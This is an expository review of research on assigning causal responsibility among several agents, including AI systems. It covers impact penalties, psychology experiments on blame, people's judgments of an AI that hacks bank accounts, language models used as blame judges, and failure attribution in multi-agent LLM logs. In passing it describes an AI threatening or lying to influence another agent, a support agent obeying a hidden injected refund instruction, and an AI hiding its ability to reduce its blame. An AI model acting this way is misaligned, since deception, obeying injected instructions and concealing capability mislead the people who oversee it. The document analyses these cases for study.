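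To catch the threat, the rule could also suppose that the threat had never been made. But it would then also catch a truthful warning that storage fees will double on Friday, which influences B in a similar way, through the cost of keeping the file. Requiring that A control the consequence would exclude this warning but still include a manager who orders an employee to delete the file or face a reprimand. Most people would accept such an order if the manager had the authority to give it. Whether A may penalize B is a question about rights, which the causal model doesn't include.

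In the last row, the threat made no difference to the records, so a penalty of 0 for the loss seems right. But threatening B was still wrong, and an impact penalty on lost records can't account for that. Designers could forbid threats and lies whatever their effects, and leave ordinary advice unpenalized.

Turner doubted that anyone could separate manipulation from normal influence without value judgments. He asked how a value-free rule would distinguish an AI that makes someone break a vase at gunpoint from one whose action leads the person to break it for their own reasons. He guessed that a better formulation, if one exists, would restrict what the agents know about each other's actions or use something like the Shapley value. The Shapley value doesn't help here because it assigns A 20 records for the lie and 20 for the honest report, which at 0.5 points per record is enough to deter A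 from both.

Turner's doubt seems justified, but the value judgments involved may be limited. Designers can forbid lies and threats without deciding which files are worth keeping, but they must still decide how an AI may influence people. For example, they must decide whether repeated reminders count as pressure and how much A must tell B before B's decision counts as B's own.

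## How people judge responsibility when several agents contribute

Many arguments about overlapping causes rely on what most people would say, for example that A caused the loss in the preemption version even though B's job was waiting. Psychologists have tested such claims by describing a group outcome to volunteers and asking them to rate how much each contributor caused it, or how responsible or blameworthy each was.

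### Do people use the but-for test?

American courts ask jurors to use the but-for test. For many years, California's standard instruction in negligence cases defined the cause of an injury partly as something without which the injury would not have occurred. *The Relation between Counterfactual ("But for") and Causal Reasoning* (Spellman and Kincannon, 2001) reviewed the psychological research on whether people reason this way. It concluded from cases with several sufficient causes that the but-for question can't be the basis of all causal judgments. It also found that answering a but-for question can change a person's later judgments about causes, so a juror's verdict may depend partly on which question comes first.

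People do care about what would have happened otherwise. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, Gerstenberg et al. showed participants collisions between objects. Some pairs of scenes showed the same events but differed in what would have happened without the candidate cause, and participants gave them very different causal ratings. The model considers whether the cause affected the occurrence of the outcome, whether it affected how the outcome came about, whether it was sufficient, and whether it was robust, meaning roughly that it would still have worked in slightly different circumstances. In the preemption version, A's command made no difference to whether the records disappeared, but it affected how they disappeared and was enough to destroy them. A model of this kind can therefore count A as a cause where the but-for test can't.

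The but-for test can also identify more causes than people do. In an example from Henne and O'Neill (2022), Mike accidentally knocks a bottle of beer. Jack is about to catch it when Peter accidentally bumps into him, and the beer spills. The spill would not have happened without the knock, or without the bump, yet both philosophers and other people tend to say that Mike caused it and Peter didn't. In a database version, A sends a delete command and B accidentally logs out the administrator who was about to cancel it. The but-for test assigns the loss of 100 records to each, but most people would probably say that only A's command caused it.

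### Blame for those who couldn't have changed the result

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, compared the but-for test with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of changes needed to make the person pivotal. In earlier experiments, every team member had the same role, so the results fitted both degree of responsibility and a simpler rule that divides blame equally among everyone who failed. Zultan and colleagues gave team members different roles to tell these two explanations apart.

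In the first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem read about a team of four chefs on a cooking show. Two each made a starter, one made the main dish and one the dessert. The team won if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter were good. The two starter chefs were *substitutes*, because one good starter was enough. Each was a *complement* to the other two chefs, because the team needed all three courses. The students rated how much each chef was to blame for the team's loss. In the second experiment, 61 students in London rated players in a computer game with the same rules. In the third, 40 people recruited online rated players under different rules.

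The table gives the average blame for one player who failed, a starter chef in the first experiment.

| Who else succeeded | Degree of responsibility | Cooking show (7-point scale) | Computer game (0 to 10) | Game with new rules (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 | 13.00 |
| A substitute | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 | 8.13 |
| One complement | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 | 12.08 |
| Both complements | 1 | not tested | 6.95 | not tested |

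If people followed the but-for test, they would assign no blame in the first three rows, because the team would have lost even if the player had succeeded. Dividing blame equally doesn't match the ratings either. It predicts that any teammate's success would raise the player's blame by the same amount, since fewer people would share it, but a substitute's success lowered the player's blame. The degree of responsibility correctly predicts that drop and the high rating in the last row. It also predicts that one complement's success would increase the player's blame, but that success made no significant difference in any of the three experiments.

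The second experiment also allows a comparison between overdetermination and joint necessity. When only the main-course player succeeded, the dessert player's failure was enough for the team to lose, but so were the two starter failures together. The dessert player therefore made no difference, like A when A and B delete the records at the same instant. When the main-course and dessert players both succeeded, each starter player's failure was necessary for the loss. Average blame was 7.07 for the dessert player in the first situation and 6.95 for a starter player in the second. Participants blamed the two about equally, although under the but-for test the dessert player did not cause the loss.

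When all four chefs failed, participants blamed the main-dish and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs, although all four had the same degree of responsibility. Zultan and colleagues suggested that people consider every way in which a person could have become pivotal, not just the shortest. If there are several ways, requiring n₁, n₂ and so on changes, their revised measure replaces k with

k = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …).

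A starter chef becomes pivotal in only one way, if the main dish and the dessert both succeed, so k = 2 and the measure is 1/3. The dessert chef becomes pivotal if the main dish and either starter succeed. That gives two ways with two changes each, so k = 1 and the measure is 1/2.

The third experiment tested this idea with four players, W, X, Y and Z. The team won only if Z succeeded and either Y or both W and X did too. When everyone failed, Z would have been pivotal if Y alone had succeeded, or if W and X both had. Z's measure is therefore 1/(2/3 + 1), or 0.6, compared with 0.5 for Y and 1/3 for W. Participants' average ratings out of 20 followed the predicted order, at 19.25 for Z, 15.35 for Y and 13.00 for W.

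The blame in the substitute row is harder to justify. If one starter was good, the other starter chef's failure had nothing to do with the team's loss, and it isn't part of a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. But the students rated that chef's blame at 4.46 on a seven-point scale. They may have been rating how badly the chef cooked, which is like blaming B for scheduling a deletion that ran on an already empty table.

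### Important beforehand or decisive afterwards

Psychologists measure both whether a person's contribution turned out to be pivotal and its *criticality*, which is how important it seems before anyone has acted. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) proposed in *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals* that judgments of responsibility depend on both.

In one of their team tasks, players 1 and 2 both had to succeed for the team to win, along with at least one of players 3 and 4. Beforehand, participants judged players 1 and 2 more critical than players 3 and 4. After a win, they held player 3 more responsible if player 4 had failed than if everyone had succeeded, because player 3 was then pivotal.

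Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, found that people judge how critical someone is mainly by the chance that the person will be pivotal for a success, rather than by the overall chance of being pivotal. The table gives the chance that a given player turns out to be pivotal in a team of two, where each player has a 50 percent chance of succeeding.

| Rule | If the team wins | If the team loses | Overall |
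|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both must succeed | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The overall chance of being pivotal is the same under both rules, but participants considered a player more critical when both players had to succeed. Across the eight team structures that 40 people rated in the 2013 study, average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the chance of being pivotal in a win, 0.62 with the overall chance, and 0.10 with the chance of being pivotal in a loss.

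Two other models did about as well on those data. One divides importance among players who can replace one another. In a later experiment that varied the players' abilities, a model based on each player's chance of being pivotal in a win fitted 50 of 70 participants best. But individuals differ a good deal. In another experiment, a model that predicted the same rating for every player fitted 17 of 40 participants best.

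This asymmetry matters for the database because each agent's criticality under the same rule depends on which outcome counts as success. Under joint necessity, A and B are each fully critical if the goal is to free space. If the goal is to protect the records, one refusal is enough, so A and B are substitutes and each has a criticality of only 1/3. If people judge safeguards as they judge team games, each of two reviewers who can veto a deletion may seem less important than a single reviewer would, although each is pivotal if both approve it. Wu and Gerstenberg, whose experiments concern replacements, explain diffusion of responsibility among bystanders in the same way. Any bystander could have helped, but each becomes less critical as their number grows.

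### Someone else could have built the ship

Two people can each be necessary for a success when only one would have been hard to replace. Replaceability is how likely it is that someone else would have done the same if this person had not. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested whether it lowers responsibility, using a fictional village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. If the carpenter had declined, the village would have asked its other carpenters one by one. If the chance that carpenter i would have agreed is pᵢ, then

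replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If two other carpenters would each have agreed 40 percent of the time, independently of each other, the probability that at least one would have agreed is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.64. Wu and Gerstenberg's model predicts that responsibility falls in proportion to this probability.

Each of the three experiments had 100 participants, half of whom judged craftspeople and half of whom judged gears in a machine with the same structure. The ship or machine always worked. In the first experiment, each contributor had zero to three possible replacements. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99 for people and 0.96 for gears. On a scale from 0 to 100, its fitted formula gives a craftsperson a rating of about 88 with no replacements, 77 with one, 70 with two and 66 with three. Even if a replacement had been certain, the formula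 would give about 60, whereas the but-for test would give 0.

Simply counting how many people were standing around could produce similar results in the first experiment, so the second experiment varied how busy the replacements were. A contributor with four busy replacements got an average responsibility rating of 69.5, compared with 63.3 for a contributor whose four replacements were mostly free. Counting people wouldn't predict this difference. The effects were small compared with the whole scale, and many participants ignored replacements. A model in which all contributors are equally responsible fit best for 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople in the first experiment, and for 17 of 50 in the second.

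The third experiment, with Stanford undergraduates, also varied how available the actual contributor had been. In an earlier theory, counterfactual potency, a person's responsibility depends on how easily one can imagine them not acting, multiplied by how likely the outcome would then have been to change. This implies that a killer who wavered is more responsible than one who was determined from the start. Wu and Gerstenberg found the opposite pattern for gears, with more responsibility going to a gear that was less likely to need replacing. The results for craftspeople leaned the same way as those for gears but were too uncertain to count as an effect. Some participants said a busy person would have put less effort into the ship, and others thought busy people were probably more skilled.

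Wu and Gerstenberg originally reported assigning participants at random to judge either people or gears. *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2025) states that the first 50 participants in each experiment judged people and the next 50 judged gears. Differences between the two conditions, such as the stronger effect of availability for gears, could therefore come from differences between earlier and later recruits. The finding that replacements lower responsibility is more secure, because each participant rated contributors with different numbers of replacements.

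The ship task has the structure of preemption, with A as the carpenter who worked and B as the one who would have stepped in. Participants held A less responsible when B could have stepped in, but they still assigned A some responsibility, whereas the but-for test assigns none. The experiments covered only good outcomes. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad ones, and cite a market experiment in which people felt less responsible for killing a mouse when others could have taken their place.

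They also apply the model to omissions. Suppose Alice asks one of three neighbors to water her plants, and he forgets. He seems less responsible if the other two would have forgotten as well.

### Broken rules and later agents

In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) found that people can judge one agent to be less of a cause of an outcome when another agent breaks a rule. Older studies of causal chains had similarly found that people rated the first agent as less of a cause when the second acted voluntarily. Kominsky and colleagues also discuss the legal idea that a later agent's conduct can displace an earlier agent's, and the nineteenth-century case *Carter v. Towne*. In that case, a merchant sold gunpowder to a child. Adults in the child's family took charge of the powder but later let the child have it, and the child was burned. The court did not hold the merchant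 liable.

Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe gave a formula for such effects in *Normality and actual causal strength* (2017). They assume that people imagine alternatives to what happened and that normal alternatives come to mind more often. If P is how normal the agent's act was, from 0 to 1, its causal strength is

(1 − P) × N + P × F.

N is 1 if the act passes the but-for test and 0 otherwise. F is the probability that the outcome would occur with the act if the other agents behaved only as normally as their own P indicates. Suppose B's command is authorized and has a P of 0.9, while A's has a P of 0.9 if authorized and 0.1 if forbidden.

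| Version | A's command | A's causal strength | B's causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity | authorized | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joint necessity | forbidden | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Overdetermination | authorized | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overdetermination | forbidden | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Under joint necessity, breaking the rule makes A more of a cause and B much less of one (the superseding effect), because B's confirmation is enough only if A also confirms, which A normally wouldn't. Under overdetermination, B's command would be enough without A's, so A's breaking the rule doesn't change B's causal strength. A's own strength falls because A's command wasn't necessary, and the formula counts an unnecessary act only to the extent that it was normal. Two studies by Icard and his coauthors confirmed this surprising prediction. When either of two acts would have been enough, participants rated an act as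 less of a cause if it was abnormal.

These results support Halpern and Hitchcock's view that causal judgment depends on what is normal, but they also complicate it. Studies of jointly necessary acts usually find that people judge abnormal acts to be more causal. In Wu and Gerstenberg's third experiment, the contributors were also jointly necessary, yet participants assigned more responsibility to the gears that were most likely to work. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that participants inferred something about the quality of the contribution. Their experiment also differed from the other studies in asking about responsibility rather than cause.

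### Responsibility for influencing others

An agent can also contribute to an outcome by influencing someone else. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, studied this using votes in a five-member club, where a proposal needed a majority. In the first experiment, some members could see another member's vote before voting. The second replaced the votes with gears that sometimes turned other gears. In the third, mentors advised mentees before a private vote. Each experiment had 50 participants, who rated only the members or gears on the winning side, from 0 to 10.

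| Experiment | Influencer | Influenced | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible votes | 8.34 if aware of being seen, 7.90 if not | 8.17 | 7.57 |
| Gears | 8.43 | 7.15 | 6.73 |
| Advice | 8.29 | 7.14 | 7.32 |

In all three experiments, participants held the influencer more responsible than an independent contributor whose vote or movement counted the same, but they didn't clearly hold the people who were influenced less responsible. In the first experiment, some participants thought that seeing another member's vote gave a member more control. When Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis allowing for more variation between participants, the differences between influenced and independent contributors were no longer reliable in any experiment.

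Mentors received an average rating of 8.47 when all their mentees voted as they did and 7.86 when none did, so participants gave some weight to the effect mentors had through their mentees' votes. But even mentors whom every mentee ignored were rated higher than the average independent voter. Participants may have been rating the role of mentor as well as its results.

If people judged A's message to B the same way, they would hold A responsible for recommending the deletion without excusing B for carrying it out. A penalty that covers only direct effects would then leave out something most people count. This doesn't mean the penalty should cover all influence, because participants raised an adviser's rating without knowing whether the advice was honest.

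### What a penalty based on these ratings would do

The ratings show that the but-for test is not a complete account of human judgment. The degree of responsibility fits them better, though it mainly matches their order, not their size. With five voters, a winning voter's degree falls from 1 after a 3–2 vote to 1/3 after a 5–0 vote. But in the club experiment with visible votes, each additional vote on the winning side lowered the average rating by only 0.07 points out of 10. The ratings also do not look like shares of a total, because participants rated each person on a separate scale and often gave everyone high scores.

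The evidence on preemption conflicts with accounts of actual cause if those accounts are meant to measure responsibility. Under Halpern's definition, A caused the loss no matter how many backups were waiting, but participants rated A less responsible as a replacement became more likely. The two could be reconciled if a backup affects how responsible A seems but not whether A was a cause.

A designer could build that reduction into a penalty. The fitted formula for craftspeople gives about 88 with no replacement and 60 when a replacement is certain. Applied to 100 records at 0.5 points each, that ratio would lower the penalty from 50 points to about 34 when another agent is certain to delete them anyway. An AI offered a reward of 10 points would still leave the records alone. With a reward of 40, it would leave them alone if it were the only agent but delete them if it expected another AI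 to do so. Two AIs that each expect the other to act could therefore still both delete the records, but only for a reward above about 34 points.

Scaling penalties by people's causal judgments about broken rules would be worse. Suppose A's command is forbidden, B's is authorized, and either is enough to delete the records. Multiplying the penalty by Icard's causal strength charges A for 10 records, or 5 points, and B for 90 records, or 45 points. If the reward is 10 points, A deletes the records and B doesn't. Participants who rated the forbidden act as less of a cause might still have blamed the agent behind it more, but a penalty based only on their causal ratings would favor the agent that broke the rule.

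Ratings and penalties also serve different purposes. A participant judges a finished event from outside, knowing the rules and everyone's conduct, and may take the outcome as evidence of somebody's effort or skill. A penalty has to influence A's conduct beforehand, when A isn't certain what B will do and can change it to lower its score. Even if people hold a contributor less responsible because others were standing by, a designer may want an AI to leave the records alone in that case, since the other agent might change its mind.

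## Judgments when one of the agents, or the judge, is an AI

The volunteers in those experiments judged people or the gears of a machine. An AI agent is harder to classify as one or the other, because it can follow an order like a tool or decide for itself how to reach a goal. People's ratings depend a good deal on whether it followed an order or decided for itself, and on whether the other agent is human.

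### Who hacked the bank?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. In most of the stories, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. Participants rated each agent from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that agent's contribution. This last question is a graded version of the but-for test, where a low rating means that participants saw the agent as necessary.

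In the first study, which had 50 participants, Henry asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to do it by hacking. The AI's average causal rating was 80.4 and Henry's was 42.2. The AI also received more blame, at 78.4 against Henry's 45. On the but-for question, participants rated the likelihood of the losses at 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without Henry.

The next two studies varied who made the decisions and who did the hacking. In some stories, Henry tells the AI to hack the bank, asks it only for money, or merely mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign. In the last case, the AI decides by itself to seek money and to steal it. In the swapped stories, the AI gives the instruction and Henry does the hacking. The table shows average ratings, rounded to whole numbers.

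| Who hacks | What the other agent asks for | Human as cause | AI as cause | Losses likely without the human | Losses likely without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | A hack | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| AI | Money | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| AI | Nothing | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |
| Human | A hack | 84 | 56 | 29 | 31 |
| Human | Money | 93 | 27 | 23 | 46 |

The first row shows that but-for ratings and causal ratings can differ. Participants thought Henry and the AI about equally necessary, but they rated Henry 20 points higher as a cause and blamed him far more (87 against 47). Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as working under Henry's control. They contrast this with an earlier study of two human agents, in which participants generally chose the one who carried out the order as the cause.

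Swapping the roles had a similar result. A person who obeyed an order to hack received a causal rating of 84, compared with 62 for an AI that obeyed the same order. Their but-for ratings, 29 and 22, were too close to count as different. The AI's freedom to choose its own goal made no detectable difference, since the second and third rows are nearly the same.

Some of the difference in these comparisons between humans and AIs could come from the participants. Carro and Lagnado recruited separately for the swapped stories, and those participants were about 45 years old on average, compared with 38 for the original stories. The swapped stories are also stranger, because the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign.

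### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

In a fourth study, with a final sample of 159 participants, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. When Henry asked for a hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway. When Henry asked only for money, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Henry went grocery shopping while it worked.

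The developer's causal rating was high in both stories, at 78 and 82. Adding the developer lowered Henry's rating from 51 to 38 in the story where he asked only for money. It did not reliably change the AI's rating.

Surprisingly, the developer's involvement also changed the but-for ratings. When Henry asked for a hack, participants now rated the likelihood of the losses without him at 59, up from 24, yet his causal rating was still 86. Perhaps they thought another customer would soon have made the same request of such a dangerous system. That would make Henry replaceable, like the carpenter whose neighbors could have built the ship, but his causal rating didn't fall as the carpenter's did. This may be because Henry's request, unlike the carpenter's work, was a crime.

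The fifth study divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Henry asked only for money, the causal ratings were 69 for the language model, 78 for the tool and 25 for Henry. With a single AI, they had been 80 for the AI and 51 for Henry. Describing the same system as two parts nearly doubled its combined rating, to 147, and halved Henry's.

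Carro and Lagnado connect this to earlier findings that each agent seems less responsible when several agents overdetermine an outcome. But the planner and the tool were jointly necessary rather than redundant, since each needed the other. If jurors reason like these participants, a lawyer could make a user seem less responsible just by describing the AI's components in more detail.

### What a chain leaves out

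In these stories, one agent prompts another, which then acts. In the fourth study, the developer contributes through the AI. Each contribution helps bring about the next step, and nobody else is trying to rob the same accounts. The stories therefore test joint necessity, with the agents acting one after another, but don't show how people judge an AI under overdetermination or preemption.

A story that tests overdetermination would need two AIs that empty the same accounts at the same instant. A story that tests preemption would need one AI that empties the accounts and a second that would have emptied them five minutes later. If people treat AIs as they treat craftspeople, they should rate the first AI lower when a second is waiting. If they see AIs as tools, they might ignore the second AI and look for the person who gave the order. Ratings of a single causal chain are compatible with either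 result.

The chain also differs from the database example because Henry's request is both earlier than the hack and a different kind of act, whereas A and B both click "confirm". Participants may have rated Henry lower because his request was innocent, because it was further from the theft, or for both reasons.

### Two drivers who both fail

An older experiment comes closer to the case of two agents sharing one task. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans about cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can take over. Each driver could be a human or a machine.

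In one type of crash, the main driver stays on course toward a pedestrian and the monitor does nothing. Either could have prevented the death by swerving, so both failures were necessary for the death. In the other type, the main driver is on a safe course and the monitor swerves into a pedestrian, so only the monitor is at fault. The table gives average ratings on a 100-point scale from 786 participants. It combines ratings of blame and causal responsibility, which did not differ significantly.

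| Main driver and monitor | Both fail: main driver | Both fail: monitor | Only the monitor errs: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 | 84 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 | 84 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 | 87 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 | 81 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed a machine about as much as a human. When both made mistakes, participants rated a machine's blame 10 to 15 points lower if its partner was human than if it was another machine, although the machine had done the same thing. Participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the gap. The gap disappeared in a separate study where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

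Awad and colleagues saw the same pattern in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a truck, and the press turned its attention to a rumor that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for the rumor. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases and suggested regulating the cars directly. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a related idea, Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system that the operator could barely control.

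The bank stories mostly fit these results. People rate Henry higher when he orders a hack and the AI obeys, so that both do wrong, but they rate the AI higher when Henry's request is innocent and only the AI does wrong. The wider evidence is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of automated vehicles from 2021 and 2025 in which people blamed the systems more than the humans, and a 2025 healthcare study in which the ratings were similar.

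If a designer scaled an AI's penalty by ratings like those in the table, the penalty would be 15 to 22 percent smaller whenever the AI failed jointly with a person. Under joint necessity, A would then have less reason to refuse a bad deletion when B is human, which is when an owner might most want a second check.

### Language models as judges

An AI can also assign the blame. For example, a company could ask a language model which member of a team was responsible for a failed project.

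In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on a fictional game show where two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength, the most force they can exert, and an effort, the fraction of that strength they use. They succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. The models read 55 scenarios and rated each contestant's blame or credit from 0 to 10. Human ratings for the same task came from an earlier experiment.

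The researchers compared the ratings with seven formulas for assigning responsibility:

- Three use what a contestant actually contributed, measured by force, strength or effort.
- Three use the chance that the result would have changed if the contestant, the partner or either of them had tried harder (after a failure) or less hard (after a success).
- The last, called the ensemble, averages the effort formula with the one that considers both contestants.

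People's ratings followed the ensemble most closely, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. Force best explained the language models' ratings overall. When two contestants tried equally hard, people blamed them about equally, while the models blamed the weaker one more. When they exerted the same force, the models rated them about the same, while people blamed the stronger one, who had made less effort, more.

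The difference can reverse a verdict. Suppose A and B must copy 100 records from a failing disk, and a partial copy is useless. A, a small AI, copies 30 records, the most it can copy in time. B can copy 100 but copies only 50, so they lose everything. If 10 records count as one unit of weight, this is a box of weight 10 with contestants of strength 3 and 10. A is already at full effort, so it can't change the result. B had 50 higher effort levels available, from 51 to 100 percent in one-point steps, and 31 of them would have saved the records, so B's chance of changing the result is 0.62. The formulas then give these blame scores, which are comparable within a row.

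| Formula | A's blame | B's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Both contestants' chances | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble | 0.10 | 0.66 |

A judge that follows force would blame A more, although A did all it could and only B could have saved the records.

The models' ratings correlated much more strongly with people's for successes (0.89, 0.79 and 0.90) than for failures (−0.11, 0.20 and 0.46). A company that checked a model's judgments only on successful projects might therefore wrongly trust it to assign blame for failed ones. In a second experiment, the models assigned bonuses instead of blame or credit, and their bonuses again followed force, whereas people's followed effort.

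*Actual or counterfactual?*, a follow-up by the same group, extended the blame and credit test to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Overall, force best predicted the ratings of most models, and the models again differed from people mainly on failures. For successes, several formulas fitted about equally well. Larger models' ratings of failures tended to be closer to people's, although force usually still fitted them better than the ensemble did. One of the smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave more blame to contestants who had lifted more, as if the question had been about credit.

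All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers calculated each rating from the probabilities the model assigned to its next word, so the models could not work through the scenario in writing first. Newer models that reason before answering may judge differently. The game also supplies every contestant's strength, which an investigator reading real logs would rarely know.

In the database case, a judge that looks at force would probably handle preemption well, because A's command deleted 100 records and B's job deleted none. It would do worse at identifying who could have prevented a loss. For example, an administrator who could have cancelled the deletion but ignored a warning would have done very little and would barely appear in the log.

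Effort is hard to judge when the agents are AIs. An investigator can see from a log that B copied 50 records, but needs separate evidence that B could have copied 100. If B's blame depends on its ability, B has a reason to hide that ability, and its operator may too.

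## Attributing failures in systems made of several AI agents

Developers also want to assign blame using real logs, which don't list each agent's strength and effort. In a typical multi-agent system, one language-model agent plans a job, another searches the web, a third writes code and a fourth checks the result. If the final answer is wrong, the developer needs to work out from a log of every step which agent made the mistake, and when. Researchers call this task failure attribution.

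The step that causes the harm often differs from the step that needs fixing. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund command lost the money, but the agent made its mistake one step earlier, when it decided to refund the order.

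### One label per failure

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 logs of failed jobs. Human experts labeled each log with one responsible agent and one decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this decisive step as the earliest step where correcting the error, and letting the job continue from there, would turn the failure into a success.

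This is the but-for test with a tie-break. If A confirms the deletion at 9:59 and B confirms it at 10:00, correcting either confirmation saves the records. Both are therefore decisive errors, and A gets the label only because A acted first. Suppose instead that a planner and a coder each put a wrong figure in a report, and either figure alone would make the report fail. Correcting one leaves the other, so no step is decisive. No step is decisive in the preemption version of the database example either, because B's job deletes the records if A doesn't. An annotator who must still name an agent in these cases needs another standard.

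Joint failures may be common in these logs. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 percent of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others said nothing while the decisive error happened, and the label attributed the failure to a different agent. If the silent agent could have caught the error, both the error and the silence were necessary for the failure.

Experts also disagree about which step to label as the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three hired experts independently examined 289 failed logs, marking every step that contributed to the failure and describing what the agent should have done. They disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The two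 have different baselines for what the agents should have done, so they can agree on everything that happened and still name different steps.

### Scores for language models as investigators

In the original Who&When tests, the best methods that used a language model to read the log found the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. The agent score is less impressive because the teams are small. *POIROT* (2026) uses 121 of the logs, of which 23 have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four, so a random guess would name the right agent in about 36 percent of them.

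Du and Chen later repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row shows results for a version of their tool, Audita, that only reads the log.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best original results | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, whole log at once | 41.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 51.1 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, repeatedly halving the log | 41.8 | 33.7 |
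| Audita, log only | 40.8 | 32.1 |

The best step score more than doubled, but the score for agents did not improve. *AgenTracer*, by contrast, reports that leading reasoning models generally score below 10 percent accuracy, and that a small model trained for the task beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18 percent on Who&When. That model was trained on about 2,500 labeled failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Scores that vary this much between teams probably depend on the prompts and scoring as well as the models. None of these models is current.

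In and colleagues argue that the low scores mostly reflect the use of a single label. When they asked models the same question several times, the models gave different answers, which matched the views of different experts. Who&When would count all but one of those answers as wrong.

A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, avoids disputes about labels by creating the failures itself. Its pipeline replays a successful job exactly up to some step, inserts an error there and lets the job continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the pipeline keeps a case only if the error turns success into failure, which gave 12,326 failed jobs. Every inserted error therefore passes the but-for test. But this selection removes any case where another agent catches the error. It also can't produce cases of overdetermination or preemption, because each job would have succeeded without the inserted error, so a tool could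 score perfectly without being tested on redundant causes.

Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found surface cues in this benchmark that can point to the error. On another benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones.

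A benchmark can allow for more than one culprit. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the created failures have several acceptable answers. The test environments in *POIROT* require a complete list of the faulty components, so a correct answer can include two agents.

### Running the job again

An investigator who can rerun the system can test a suspect step instead of guessing from the log. The basic method is to restore the system to its state just before that step, change the step, rerun the rest of the job and check whether the job now succeeds.

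Tools differ in how they change the step. *AgenTracer* replaces the action with a correct one. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, describe a similar tool, CausalFlow, which substitutes a feasible alternative and checks whether the failure becomes a success. Shah's main method instead has the same agent decide again many times from the same state and compares how often the job fails. If the agent would make the same mistake every time, the step seems to have no effect under Shah's method, whereas replacing the action would show that it was decisive.

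Rerunning a step has another complication, because it also changes everything that follows. Suppose an agent reads a request, decides whether to delete the records, and then runs the command. It decides to delete them 30 percent of the time, and it did so in the logged run. Rerunning from either of the first two steps lowers the chance of a loss from 100 to 30 percent, while rerunning from the third leaves it at 100. Shah therefore picks the latest step where rerunning still has a clear effect, which here is the decision.

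This rule gives a misleading answer when two steps are jointly necessary. If A confirms at 9:59 and B at 10:00, Shah's rule selects B's confirmation, while the Who&When label goes to A's. Both results follow from their definitions, but each leaves out one of the two necessary confirmations.

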